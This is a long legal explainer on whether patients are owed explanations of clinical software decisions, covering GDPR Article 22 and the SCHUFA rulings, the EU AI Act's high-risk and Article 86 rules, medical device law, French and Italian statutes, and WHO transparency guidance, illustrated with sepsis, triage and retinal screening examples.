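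On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the earlier judgments in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA, and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. The cases depend on whether the company that received the score based its decision about the contract largely on it, according to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but Hesse (2026) adds in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. The dispute in Germany is mainly about when people are entitled to an explanation.

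The CJEU has also ruled that a controller can reject an access request as abusive if the person made it only to claim damages afterwards (*Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-526/24*, 2026). The March 2026 ruling concerned a request made to a family-run optician by someone who had signed up for its newsletter. A hospital could rarely rely on this exception, because a patient who wants to know why software moved them to another ward has an obvious reason to ask.

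## Do GDPR explanation rights apply when a doctor makes the final decision?

GDPR explanation rights usually don't apply when a doctor makes the final decision. The right to an explanation that the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* belongs to people affected by automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. If a doctor really considers the case before deciding, the hospital probably doesn't have to explain the software's score, although it still has to tell patients how it uses their data. The answer is less clear when a doctor is formally in charge but nearly always does what the software suggests.

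### The three conditions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions that must all be met for this right to apply: there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision," but recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In a hospital, moving a patient to another ward or discharging them from a screening program would be a decision. Calculating a sepsis score that nobody uses would only be "profiling," which includes automated predictions about a person's health, and Article 22 does not apply to profiling alone.

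Clinical decisions rarely change a patient's legal rights, so the last condition usually depends on whether the effects are "similarly significant." The EU's data protection authorities list decisions that affect access to health services as an example in their guidelines on automated decisions, finalized in February 2018. An automatic reminder to book a blood test would probably not qualify.

Although the article describes a right, the CJEU has read it as a prohibition in principle, so individuals do not have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* A hospital could therefore break the rule even if no patient objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

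### What counts as human involvement

Under the 2018 guidelines, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person as a "token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as a reviewer. The guidelines also tell controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they use).

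A hospital could fail this test in several ways. A receptionist who clicks "confirm" lacks the competence to change a medical decision. A junior doctor who needs a senior colleague's signature to override the software may lack the authority. A specialist who sees the score but not the patient's chart cannot consider all the relevant data. In 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority added practical concerns, such as whether reviewers have enough time and whether the screen steers them toward the software's answer.

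The controller should also expect to have to prove that a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement appeared to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown, for example, what qualifications the reviewers had. A hospital can easily show that its doctors are qualified, but it would also need evidence that they used their judgment.

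A doctor does not have to understand the model to be meaningfully involved in the decision. For example, the doctor could examine a patient, conclude that the fast heartbeat comes from pain and dismiss the model's score of 62%, even if nobody can say how its decision trees produced that number. The AI Act's separate human oversight duty will put a person in many of these processes, but the person's presence alone would not satisfy the GDPR.

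### When a score is itself the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a human make the final decision. A bank had refused a loan to a customer, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no automated decision because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application, according to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*.

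The court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's account that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that bank employees' involvement made no difference because they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

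The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

This reasoning could well apply to hospitals, because the court gave "decision" a broad meaning and a doctor can follow a score as routinely as a loan officer does. The vendor may also be the only party that knows how the score works.

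A hospital would answer that the ruling concerns people's ability to pay and their contracts, not their medical treatment. Unlike a loan refusal, which ends the application, an alert usually leads to an examination that produces information the score did not include. The gap in protection also looks smaller because the hospital is normally the controller for both the score and the treatment, and the vendor works on its instructions, so the patient has only one organisation to ask.

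The patient can ask the hospital to explain the score, but the hospital may have no duty to do so if a doctor's signature takes the case outside Article 22, and the vendor has no duty either. This weakens the last argument, because OQ would have been in the same position if SCHUFA had won. The court's reasoning therefore applies to medicine more clearly than the wording of its ruling does.

It also remains unclear how strong the reliance must be. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* asks what "draws strongly" means in practice, and the German litigation over SCHUFA's scores still depends on the answer. A hospital cannot settle the question by measuring how often doctors agree with the software. Suppose a ward receives 100 sepsis alerts in a month and starts antibiotics after 96 of them. Doctors may have examined all 100 patients and found another explanation for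 four. Or nurses may have started treatment under a standing protocol, with a doctor signing the forms at the end of the shift. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, but only the first would include meaningful human involvement.

### Three clinical cases

Some software screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor. It photographs their retinas, looks for damage that can lead to blindness, and either refers them to an eye specialist or tells them to come back in a year. Sending a patient home is clearly an Article 22 decision, because no human is involved and a patient with missed disease could lose their sight before the next appointment.

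The referrals are less clear, because the clinic could argue that a referral only gives the patient access to a doctor, who then makes the real decision. But it could not use that doctor's involvement to defend the discharges. In *Is that your final decision?*, a 2021 article on automated decisions with several stages, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale use the term "selective automation" for a process that may have adequate human input overall while some people receive none. If a specialist checks a random 5% of the discharges, the other 95% are still fully automated.

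The contested case is a sepsis alert that a busy ward always follows. A patient seeking an explanation would cite SCHUFA and the 2018 guidelines to argue that staff who always comply have no actual influence on the result. The hospital would reply that a nurse went to the bedside, that a doctor prescribed the antibiotics, and that both could have done otherwise.

The hospital should win if someone who could withhold treatment assessed each patient before treatment began. If the protocol tells nurses to start antibiotics whenever the score passes 50%, and doctors sign afterwards without looking, the patient has the better argument. The CJEU has not decided this question for a clinical alert, so a hospital that relies on the doctor's role takes a legal risk.

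A further problem is that no human reviews the results of patients who never trigger an alert, such as one whose score stays at 40%. Binns and Veale warn that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes despite human input at the end, and that it can be hard to say at which step the decision is made. If nurses still check every patient every four hours, the lack of an alert probably decides nothing. But if the hospital has reduced those checks because it trusts the software, the lack of an alert determines who gets attention and starts to look like an automated decision to leave a patient alone.

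Article 22 clearly does not apply when a radiologist reads the scan and records an opinion before looking at the software's result and writing the report. The radiologist has the competence and authority to decide, and formed a view before the software could influence it. The answer would change only if the hospital's rules took the decision away, for example by making the software's result prevail whenever the two disagreed. A program that reports normal scans by itself and sends only the abnormal ones to a radiologist would resemble the retinal software.

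### Health data and the need for consent or a law

A hospital that lets software decide faces a stricter rule than a bank. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data but lists exceptions. Hospitals mostly rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis and treatment by people bound by professional secrecy, so they don't need to ask for consent every time they look at a blood test.

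Under Article 22(4), a solely automated decision may use health data only if the patient has given explicit consent or if EU or national law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The hospital must also have suitable safeguards for the patient's rights. It can therefore rely on the ordinary legal basis for providing care to calculate a sepsis score, but not to let the score alone decide treatment. A private clinic cannot rely on its contract with the patient either, unless it also has explicit consent.

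The retinal clinic could ask patients to consent to automated decisions. Their consent would have to be specific and freely given, so a line in the admission form would not be enough. In practice, the clinic would need to offer human screening to anyone who declined, without a penalty such as a much longer wait.

Consent is often impractical in sepsis, because many patients are confused or unconscious. Article 9 has an exception for protecting the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22(4) doesn't include that exception either. A hospital would probably need specific legislation to let software start treatment by itself. Keeping a doctor in charge is much simpler, and it also removes the right to an explanation.

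### What patients are owed when Article 22 does not apply

A patient whose scan was read by a radiologist still has the GDPR's general transparency rights. The hospital must tell the patient why it uses their personal data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. Under Recital 60, it should also tell the patient about any profiling and its consequences. The patient still has the right to a copy of their data under Article 15.

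Article 15(1)(h) requires controllers to disclose the existence of automated decisions under Article 22 and, "at least in those cases," to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Whether the hospital must also explain the logic when a doctor makes the final decision depends on how "at least in those cases" is interpreted.

On the wider reading, "at least" sets a minimum, so the duty may also apply to other cases, such as a score that strongly influences a doctor. Recital 63 supports this reading because it refers to a right to know the logic involved in *any* automatic processing of personal data. On the narrower reading, the duty covers only Article 22 decisions, and controllers may volunteer more. The 2018 guidelines support this reading because they describe giving the same information in other cases as good practice.

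Courts will probably adopt the narrower reading, under which Article 15(1)(h) covers only automated decisions. In SCHUFA, the CJEU reasoned that the claimant, OQ, could not have obtained the information listed in that article from the credit agency if the agency had made no automated decision. This gap in protection would not have existed if the article already covered any influential score. But the court was not asked to interpret the article's phrase "at least in those cases," so the question is still open. A hospital that can easily explain a score has little reason to refuse a patient's request just to test the narrower reading.

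### How authorities have acted in health care

The best-known enforcement cases come from Italy. In December 2022, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined three public health agencies in the region of Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each. They had used algorithms on patients' records to classify people by their risk of complications from Covid-19. The Garante found that the agencies had no adequate legal basis, had not properly informed the patients and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. It also ordered them to delete the resulting data.

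The agencies could have committed all three violations with either a points table or a black-box model. The findings also did not depend on whether a doctor made the final decision, because a hospital needs a legal basis and must inform patients in either case. When a doctor does make the final decision, breaching these ordinary duties is a more immediate risk for the hospital than breaching Article 22.

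In 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, published ten principles for AI in national health services. Three of them come from rulings by Italy's highest administrative court. Patients should be able to know that an automated process exists and receive meaningful information about its logic. A human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. Controllers should prevent algorithmic discrimination by using reliable systems and correcting errors. The document applies the first principle to public health services with little attention to the limits of Article 22, so it goes further than the narrow reading of Article 15. Because the document is only guidance, a patient would still have to base a claim on the GDPR or national law.

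The same year, the Garante asked the Veneto region about reports that software, instead of family doctors, would decide how urgently patients needed appointments. Such a system would raise the Article 22 question directly, because a patient's place in the queue affects their access to care.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, published on 19 November 2025, would amend several EU digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under one of the three existing exceptions. It also proposed widening the contract exception. According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, an automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if the controller could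 have made it another way.

The European Commission's proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR would help lenders more than hospitals, because it would replace only the first two paragraphs and leave the limit on health data in place. A clinic would still need explicit consent or a law that allows it to use health data in automated decisions.

The Council of the EU has resisted the new structure. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the structure's apparent removal from an early compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions and explains the point about contracts in a recital. A May draft from the Council (2026) repeats the limit on health data but does not specify how much a doctor must do for a decision to stop being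 solely automated, so it would not settle the sepsis case.

The Commission proposed another amendment that may matter more to patients. It would have let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A hospital might have tried to use this against a patient who wanted records for a negligence claim, even though the CJEU ruled in October 2023 that a dentist's patient could have a free first copy for that purpose. The Council's May draft instead requires the controller to show an "abusive intention," which would be much harder in such a case.

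The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). In the European Parliament, a June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in the civil liberties committee's earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The two institutions can start negotiating a final text only after that, and the current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

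## What do the EU AI Act, device law and national laws add?

The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk clinical software to help hospitals interpret its output, and will require hospitals to put competent people in charge of the software. It will also entitle some patients to an explanation of a decision that a doctor made with the software's help, a right the GDPR usually does not give them. But this right covers only listed uses, and most diagnostic software is not on the list. A 2021 French law already goes further by making developers responsible for the explainability of medical software trained on large datasets.

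### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act applies to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If a committee of doctors drew up the sepsis points table from experience, the Act would probably not cover it. The Act clearly covers the averaged trees. It is less clear whether it covers a table whose points the developers calculated from past admissions.

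The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for an AI system to become high-risk. Under Article 6(1), the system must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and a parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk because Annex III lists its use.

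The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. The manufacturer then needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that national authorities approve to assess devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-based devices are automatically high-risk under the AI Act, because most need this certificate.

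Software that a hospital builds for its own patients is an exception. The main guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together is MDCG 2025-6, from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board, which both represent national governments. MDCG (2025) concludes that in-house devices are not high-risk, because no notified body has to assess them. A hospital that trained the sepsis score itself would therefore avoid duties that a vendor of the same model would face. Both bodies acknowledge that in-house devices carry risks and promise further advice on them.

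Annex III covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. It also covers software for pricing health insurance, ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so software that ranks patients by predicted health would have difficulty using it.

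Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) summarizes examples from the Commission's draft. A system that sets the order of patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, while a tool that manages medical appointments is not. Adding a doctor's review does not take a listed system out of the high-risk class, because the Act already requires human oversight of all high-risk systems.

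### What vendors must tell hospitals

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs.

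For the sepsis score, the instructions might state that 62% is the estimated chance of sepsis within 12 hours and list the groups of patients for whom the score is unreliable.

It is disputed whether Article 13 requires more than good instructions. Kiseleva and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft didn't define "interpretation" or specify which measures would satisfy the legislator. The final Act doesn't define "interpretation" either, and there are three plausible readings.

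Article 13 of the AI Act does not appear to require every high-risk system to use an interpretable model, meaning one whose workings people can follow. It requires deployers to be able to interpret the system's output, and calls only for an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. It also tells providers to describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output "where applicable", a qualifier that would make little sense if every high-risk model had to be interpretable. Recital 72 offers some support for the stricter reading, since it refers to deployers' understanding of how the system works.

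A middle reading would require the provider of a black-box model to add post-hoc explanations, such as feature attributions. The MDCG guidance comes close to this reading. It describes explainability as a binding obligation for high-risk devices, and says that manufacturers must ensure deployers can understand the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour", with the help of interpretation tools and suitable screens. But the guidance is not legally binding, and it states the duty more strongly than Article 13 does. It also doesn't specify a method or how accurate an explanation must be.

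The least demanding reading, that good instructions are enough, gives too little weight to the design duty, although it fits the words "where applicable". Suppose software analyses a scan of 300 images and reports only "abnormal", so the radiologist cannot tell which image prompted the result. A manual explaining the word "abnormal" would not make that output usable, but an outline around the suspicious area might.

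The best interpretation is probably that the provider must supply whatever the intended user needs to act sensibly on the output. This will sometimes include a case-level explanation but will rarely, if ever, require an interpretable model. Technical standards will settle much of this in practice, because a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. Those standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the duties.

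### What hospitals must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to consider but does not require them.

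The amount of human control depends on the setting. MDCG says a highly autonomous surgical device, for example, should not let a human intervene at critical moments if that would put the patient at risk. Oversight is simpler for the sepsis score, where a nurse must be able to examine the patient and dismiss the alert.

Article 26 requires the hospital itself to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the score starts missing cases after a laboratory changes its lactate test, the hospital may have to stop using the score and tell the vendor. Neither article guarantees that oversight will catch errors, which depends on how clinicians respond to software.

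Article 26(11) also requires hospitals to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them, but only if Annex III lists the system. It does not require a hospital to tell a patient that software read their scan. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a symptom chatbot, unless this is obvious. This requirement has applied since August 2026, whatever the system's risk class.

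### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. When a hospital is the deployer, the patient asks the hospital rather than the vendor. The right applies if the deployer based a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the current text.

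The hospital must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in reaching the decision, and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 can apply even when a nurse or doctor made the final choice because, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and public values, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence over Article 86. Article 86 therefore matters most where a human was meaningfully involved in the decision and the GDPR right is unavailable.

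A patient whom an emergency department left waiting might receive this answer:

> Software used your pulse, temperature and answers at reception to rank you as less urgent. A triage nurse saw the ranking, examined you and agreed, mainly because your breathing and blood pressure were normal. The nurse could have moved you up the queue.

This answer explains the software's role and gives the nurse's reasons, so it probably satisfies the article's wording. It does not explain how the software weighed a pulse of 118. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC would therefore want to know whether the patient could use the answer to object. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it interpreted the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it might also require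 the hospital to identify the inputs that mattered most. Even then, the hospital would not have to disclose the model.

### A triage tool, a scan reader and the sepsis score

The same patient could meet three AI systems in one night and have a right to an explanation for only one of them.

| Product | Route to high-risk status | Must the hospital disclose its use under Article 26? | Does Article 86 apply? |
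|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-triage tool | Annex III, and often device law as well | Yes, though less certain if it is also a device | Yes, with the same uncertainty |
| Scan reader | Device law | No | No |
| Sepsis alert on a ward | Device law | No | No, unless it counts as emergency triage |

The triage tool causes the most legal difficulty because it may also be a medical device. MDCG says that where both annexes apply, "Annex I alone should prevail." If that were true for every purpose, patients would lose their Article 86 right as soon as the vendor certified the tool as a device. Osborne Clarke, by contrast, reads the Commission's 2026 draft as applying the two routes concurrently. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a less decisive passage, which places such tools under Annex I and calls for "streamlined and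 consistent compliance with sectoral laws."

The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) settles part of the question. It amends the AI Act and is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR. If a system falls under both annexes, the provider must follow the assessment procedure in device law. The amendment covers only that procedure, and under it, one system can belong to both annexes. MDCG's sentence also appears in an answer about assessment procedures. Since Article 86 depends on whether Annex III lists the system, the patient seems to have the better argument.

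Scan-reading software that wrongly finds no tumor could do more harm than a two-hour wait in an emergency department, yet diagnosis as such is not an Annex III use. The GDPR will not usually fill this gap if a radiologist also read the scan.

The sepsis alert falls outside Article 86 when it monitors patients already on a ward. If a vendor sold the same model to rank people in an emergency waiting room, it would be a triage system. The patient's right to an explanation therefore depends on the product's intended purpose, even when the model and the danger are the same.

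The Commission's draft might narrow this gap. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft treats software that infers the stage of a disease from a patient's gait as biometric categorization, which is another Annex III use. The draft also counts heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data. Under that reading, patients could claim Article 86 explanations from hospitals that use some diagnostic devices. Applying it to a sepsis score that receives a single heart-rate figure seems a stretch, and the draft is not binding.

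### What device law asks for

The MDR requires manufacturers to show through a clinical evaluation that a device is safe and performs as intended, but it does not give anyone a right to an explanation of an output. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and ensure that its results are repeatable and reliable. They must also reduce the risk of user error, taking account of users' knowledge and training.

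Instructions for use must state the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. For class III devices, the manufacturer must also write a public summary of safety and clinical performance that, where relevant, patients can understand. A black-box sepsis score with good validation evidence and a clear manual could meet all of these requirements.

Notified bodies get more information than hospitals do because they have access to the technical file, which according to MDCG must describe how the software processes inputs and generates outputs. But they review only a sample of these files. For class IIa devices, they check at least one representative product in each category, and for most class IIb devices, at least one in each generic group. MDCG confirms that this sampling will continue for high-risk AI. A company with several similar scan-reading products might therefore obtain a certificate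 without any outside expert examining the file for the product a hospital buys.

The same guidance acknowledges that device law does not "explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" and describes the AI Act as a complement. Manufacturers can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and a notified body can assess it in one procedure. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, agrees that an integrated procedure is still the plan. It notes that the requirements would have applied to manufacturers either way, directly through the AI Act or through device law after legislators had copied them into it.

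### When the duties start

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start of the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. MDCG 2025-6 still uses the previous device date of 2 August 2027. A triage tool that is also a device could fall under either new date, so a cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier one.

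The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. The Austrian social ministry's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. That date still seems formally right, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only later. The MDCG reasoned in 2025 that a device could not be high-risk before its classification rule applied. By the same logic, patients cannot use Article 86 before December 2027.

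Older products may be exempt for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company could launch the averaged trees in July 2028 and sell them unchanged in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include systems sold to public hospitals. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave a model unchanged, even if retraining would make it more accurate.

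### The dispute over two sets of rules

Device makers wanted device law to contain all the AI requirements for their products. Machinery makers got a similar arrangement in the Omnibus, but device makers did not. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the European Parliament supported the device makers, but the Council wanted parallel requirements and prevailed. The trade association argues that device law is already rigorous, and that a second layer of rules adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising standards.

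DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of the wider technology industry. It says the change will save a typical small machinery manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year, and that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. The saving is an upper estimate for machinery, so it is weak evidence of a device maker's costs, especially if one file and one assessment can satisfy both laws.

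Machinery makers will also have to meet requirements equivalent to the AI Act's, which the Commission must write into machinery law to apply by 2 August 2028.

According to its recitals, the EU AI Act applies alongside device law because it addresses bias, unpredictable behavior, attacks on models and lack of transparency, which general product laws do not specifically cover. The Act also adds duties for hospitals, whereas device law mainly regulates manufacturers. Article 26 covers who should oversee the software and when a hospital should stop using it.

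Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, raises a more serious practical problem, which is that there may be too little time to assess devices. Notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB expected that the procedure might not open until early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate them and then assess every device. It predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" if current policies continued. The final Omnibus lets suitably qualified notified bodies start work under their existing status, but they must apply for the new designation within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force, by January 2028.

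The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can follow it instead of the corresponding AI Act duties. This power covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Articles 26 or 86. The overlap is easiest to show for instructions for use and harder to show for the duty to make output interpretable to deployers, because the MDR has no direct equivalent.

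The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law, COM(2025) 1023, would go further. Taylor Wessing explains that it would make device law the primary framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer whom Eglovitch interviewed, expects legislators to put the AI-specific duties in rules under the MDR. The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026, MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described the revision as ongoing and the next opportunity to settle the issue.

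If that revision moved devices to the same part of Annex I as machinery, most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to devices. Patients assessed by a triage tool certified as a device could then lose the right to an explanation under Article 86, unless the new device law included a similar right.

### France and Italy

French law explicitly requires explainability (*explicabilité*), a term that the AI Act's articles do not use. Article L.4001-3 of the public health code, added by the 2021 bioethics law, covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from massive datasets. Their designers must ensure that how the algorithm works is explainable to users.

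The duty concerns how the algorithm works in general, so a list of reasons shown with a single alert might not satisfy it. But the article does not define explainability, require an interpretable model or set a penalty. A vendor could argue that a plain-language account of the inputs, the training data and how the trees vote is enough. The users are presumably the health professionals, because the article deals with patients separately.

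A professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must ensure that the patient has been told about its use and, where relevant, the resulting interpretation. Professionals must also have access to the patient data the software used and its results. At the hospital in Lyon, the sepsis patient should therefore learn that software assessed them and what it found, although the AI Act would not require the hospital to tell them.

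The French duty on designers may be open to challenge under EU law. The MDR generally prevents countries from restricting the sale of devices that comply with it, and the AI Act aims to set uniform rules for AI products. If France tried to block a certified scan reader because it was not explainable enough, the manufacturer would have strong grounds to object. The duty to inform patients is less open to challenge because it regulates medical practice. The article leaves it to a ministerial order to specify which devices it covers and how professionals should use them.

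Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know that AI is being used in their care. The right covers scan readers and ward alerts, which Article 26(11) of the AI Act leaves out. Article 7 of the Italian law also requires health-care AI to be reliable and regularly checked and updated, and bans using it to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

The Italian law lists explainability among its general principles but does not give patients a right to an explanation of an output. An earlier version of the bill would have entitled them to information about the logic behind the decision, but the enacted article omits this. The law also states that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, so it is difficult to derive a duty on vendors from the general principle.

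Article 7 leaves every final decision to medical professionals. This would make it hard for an Italian clinic to let software discharge people from eye screening without a doctor. It also means that patients of clinics that obey the law will rarely have a GDPR right to an explanation.

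## What does the WHO mean by transparency and intelligibility?

The WHO uses "transparency" to mean that developers and health institutions publish or document facts about a system. The goal is intelligibility, which means that the people concerned should be able to understand the system. The WHO wants developers to make their software explainable as well as document it, which is more than HIPAA or EU device law requires. However, its guidance is not binding, and it allows the use of a black-box system that has been well tested.

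### How the WHO wrote its guidance

In September 2019, the WHO's Director-General convened a group of about 20 experts to address the growing use of AI in health care. According to the WHO, they specialized in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights, and some came from health ministries. They deliberated for 18 months, and the WHO published the result, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in June 2021.

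The ITU edition lists the other participants. An FDA official observed the process, and the outside reviewers included people from the European Medicines Agency, the World Medical Association and the digital-rights group Access Now. Speakers from Google and the Chinese technology company Tencent addressed the experts' meetings, but no technology company was represented in the group's membership.

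The group agreed on six principles. AI for health should respect people's autonomy; serve the public by promoting well-being and safety; be transparent, explainable and intelligible; have someone accountable for its results; include everyone fairly; and stay responsive and sustainable.

### What the third principle asks for

The WHO's third principle is that AI should be intelligible to developers, users and regulators. The executive summary also lists medical professionals and patients. The guidance sets different conditions for transparency and for explainability.

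Transparency requires developers to publish or document enough information before they design and deploy a system, and to keep it up to date after the system is approved. Under the guidance, this information should allow the public to debate how the system should work and whether anyone should use it, evaluators to find errors, and regulators to audit the system if something goes wrong. Hospitals and public health agencies should also regularly publish information. The examples below are invented for the sepsis score.

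| What the guidance wants disclosed | What this could mean for the sepsis score |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Staff measure lactate promptly when they suspect an infection |
| Limitations | The score is unreliable in patients who take drugs that slow the heart |
| Operating protocols | A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes of an alert |
| How developers collected, processed and labeled the data | The records came from three city hospitals, and two doctors decided which patients had had sepsis |
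| How developers built the model | They averaged several hundred decision trees |
| How the hospital decided to adopt the system | A committee compared it with the existing paper checklist |
| Its uses and its role in decisions | It prompts an examination, and a doctor decides on treatment |
| Plans for evaluation | The hospital counts missed cases every six months |

The WHO wants information available before design begins, which is unusually early; American vendors supplied model cards with a finished product. Before design, a vendor can state the purpose of the score and where the training records will come from, but it can't report an error rate. Because the WHO asks for information to be "published or documented", a vendor could also keep a thorough file for inspectors and publish nothing, which would help with an audit but not with a public debate.

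The WHO's demand for explainability is weaker than its demand for transparency. Systems should be explainable "to the extent possible" and according to the capacity of the people receiving the explanation. Developers should adapt the information to different groups, including marginalized ones, so giving every patient the same leaflet in technical English would not be enough.

The guidance leaves unclear whether "possible" means possible for the model a developer has chosen or possible given the other models it could have chosen. Under the first reading, a vendor that chose the averaged trees could say that it has explained them as far as anyone can. Under the second, a hospital could reply that the vendor might have chosen the points table, which a nurse can follow in full. The second reading puts more pressure on developers because it applies to their choice of model, while the first would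 let a vendor weaken its own duty by building something more complicated.

### Whether a well-tested black box is acceptable

The guidance acknowledges a possible trade-off between full explainability and accuracy but doesn't say how to resolve it. Suppose the points table and the trees each miss 30 of every 100 sepsis cases. The third principle then favors the table, since the trees are harder to explain and no more accurate. If the trees miss only 20, the hospital has to weigh ten more detected cases per 100 against a weaker explanation.

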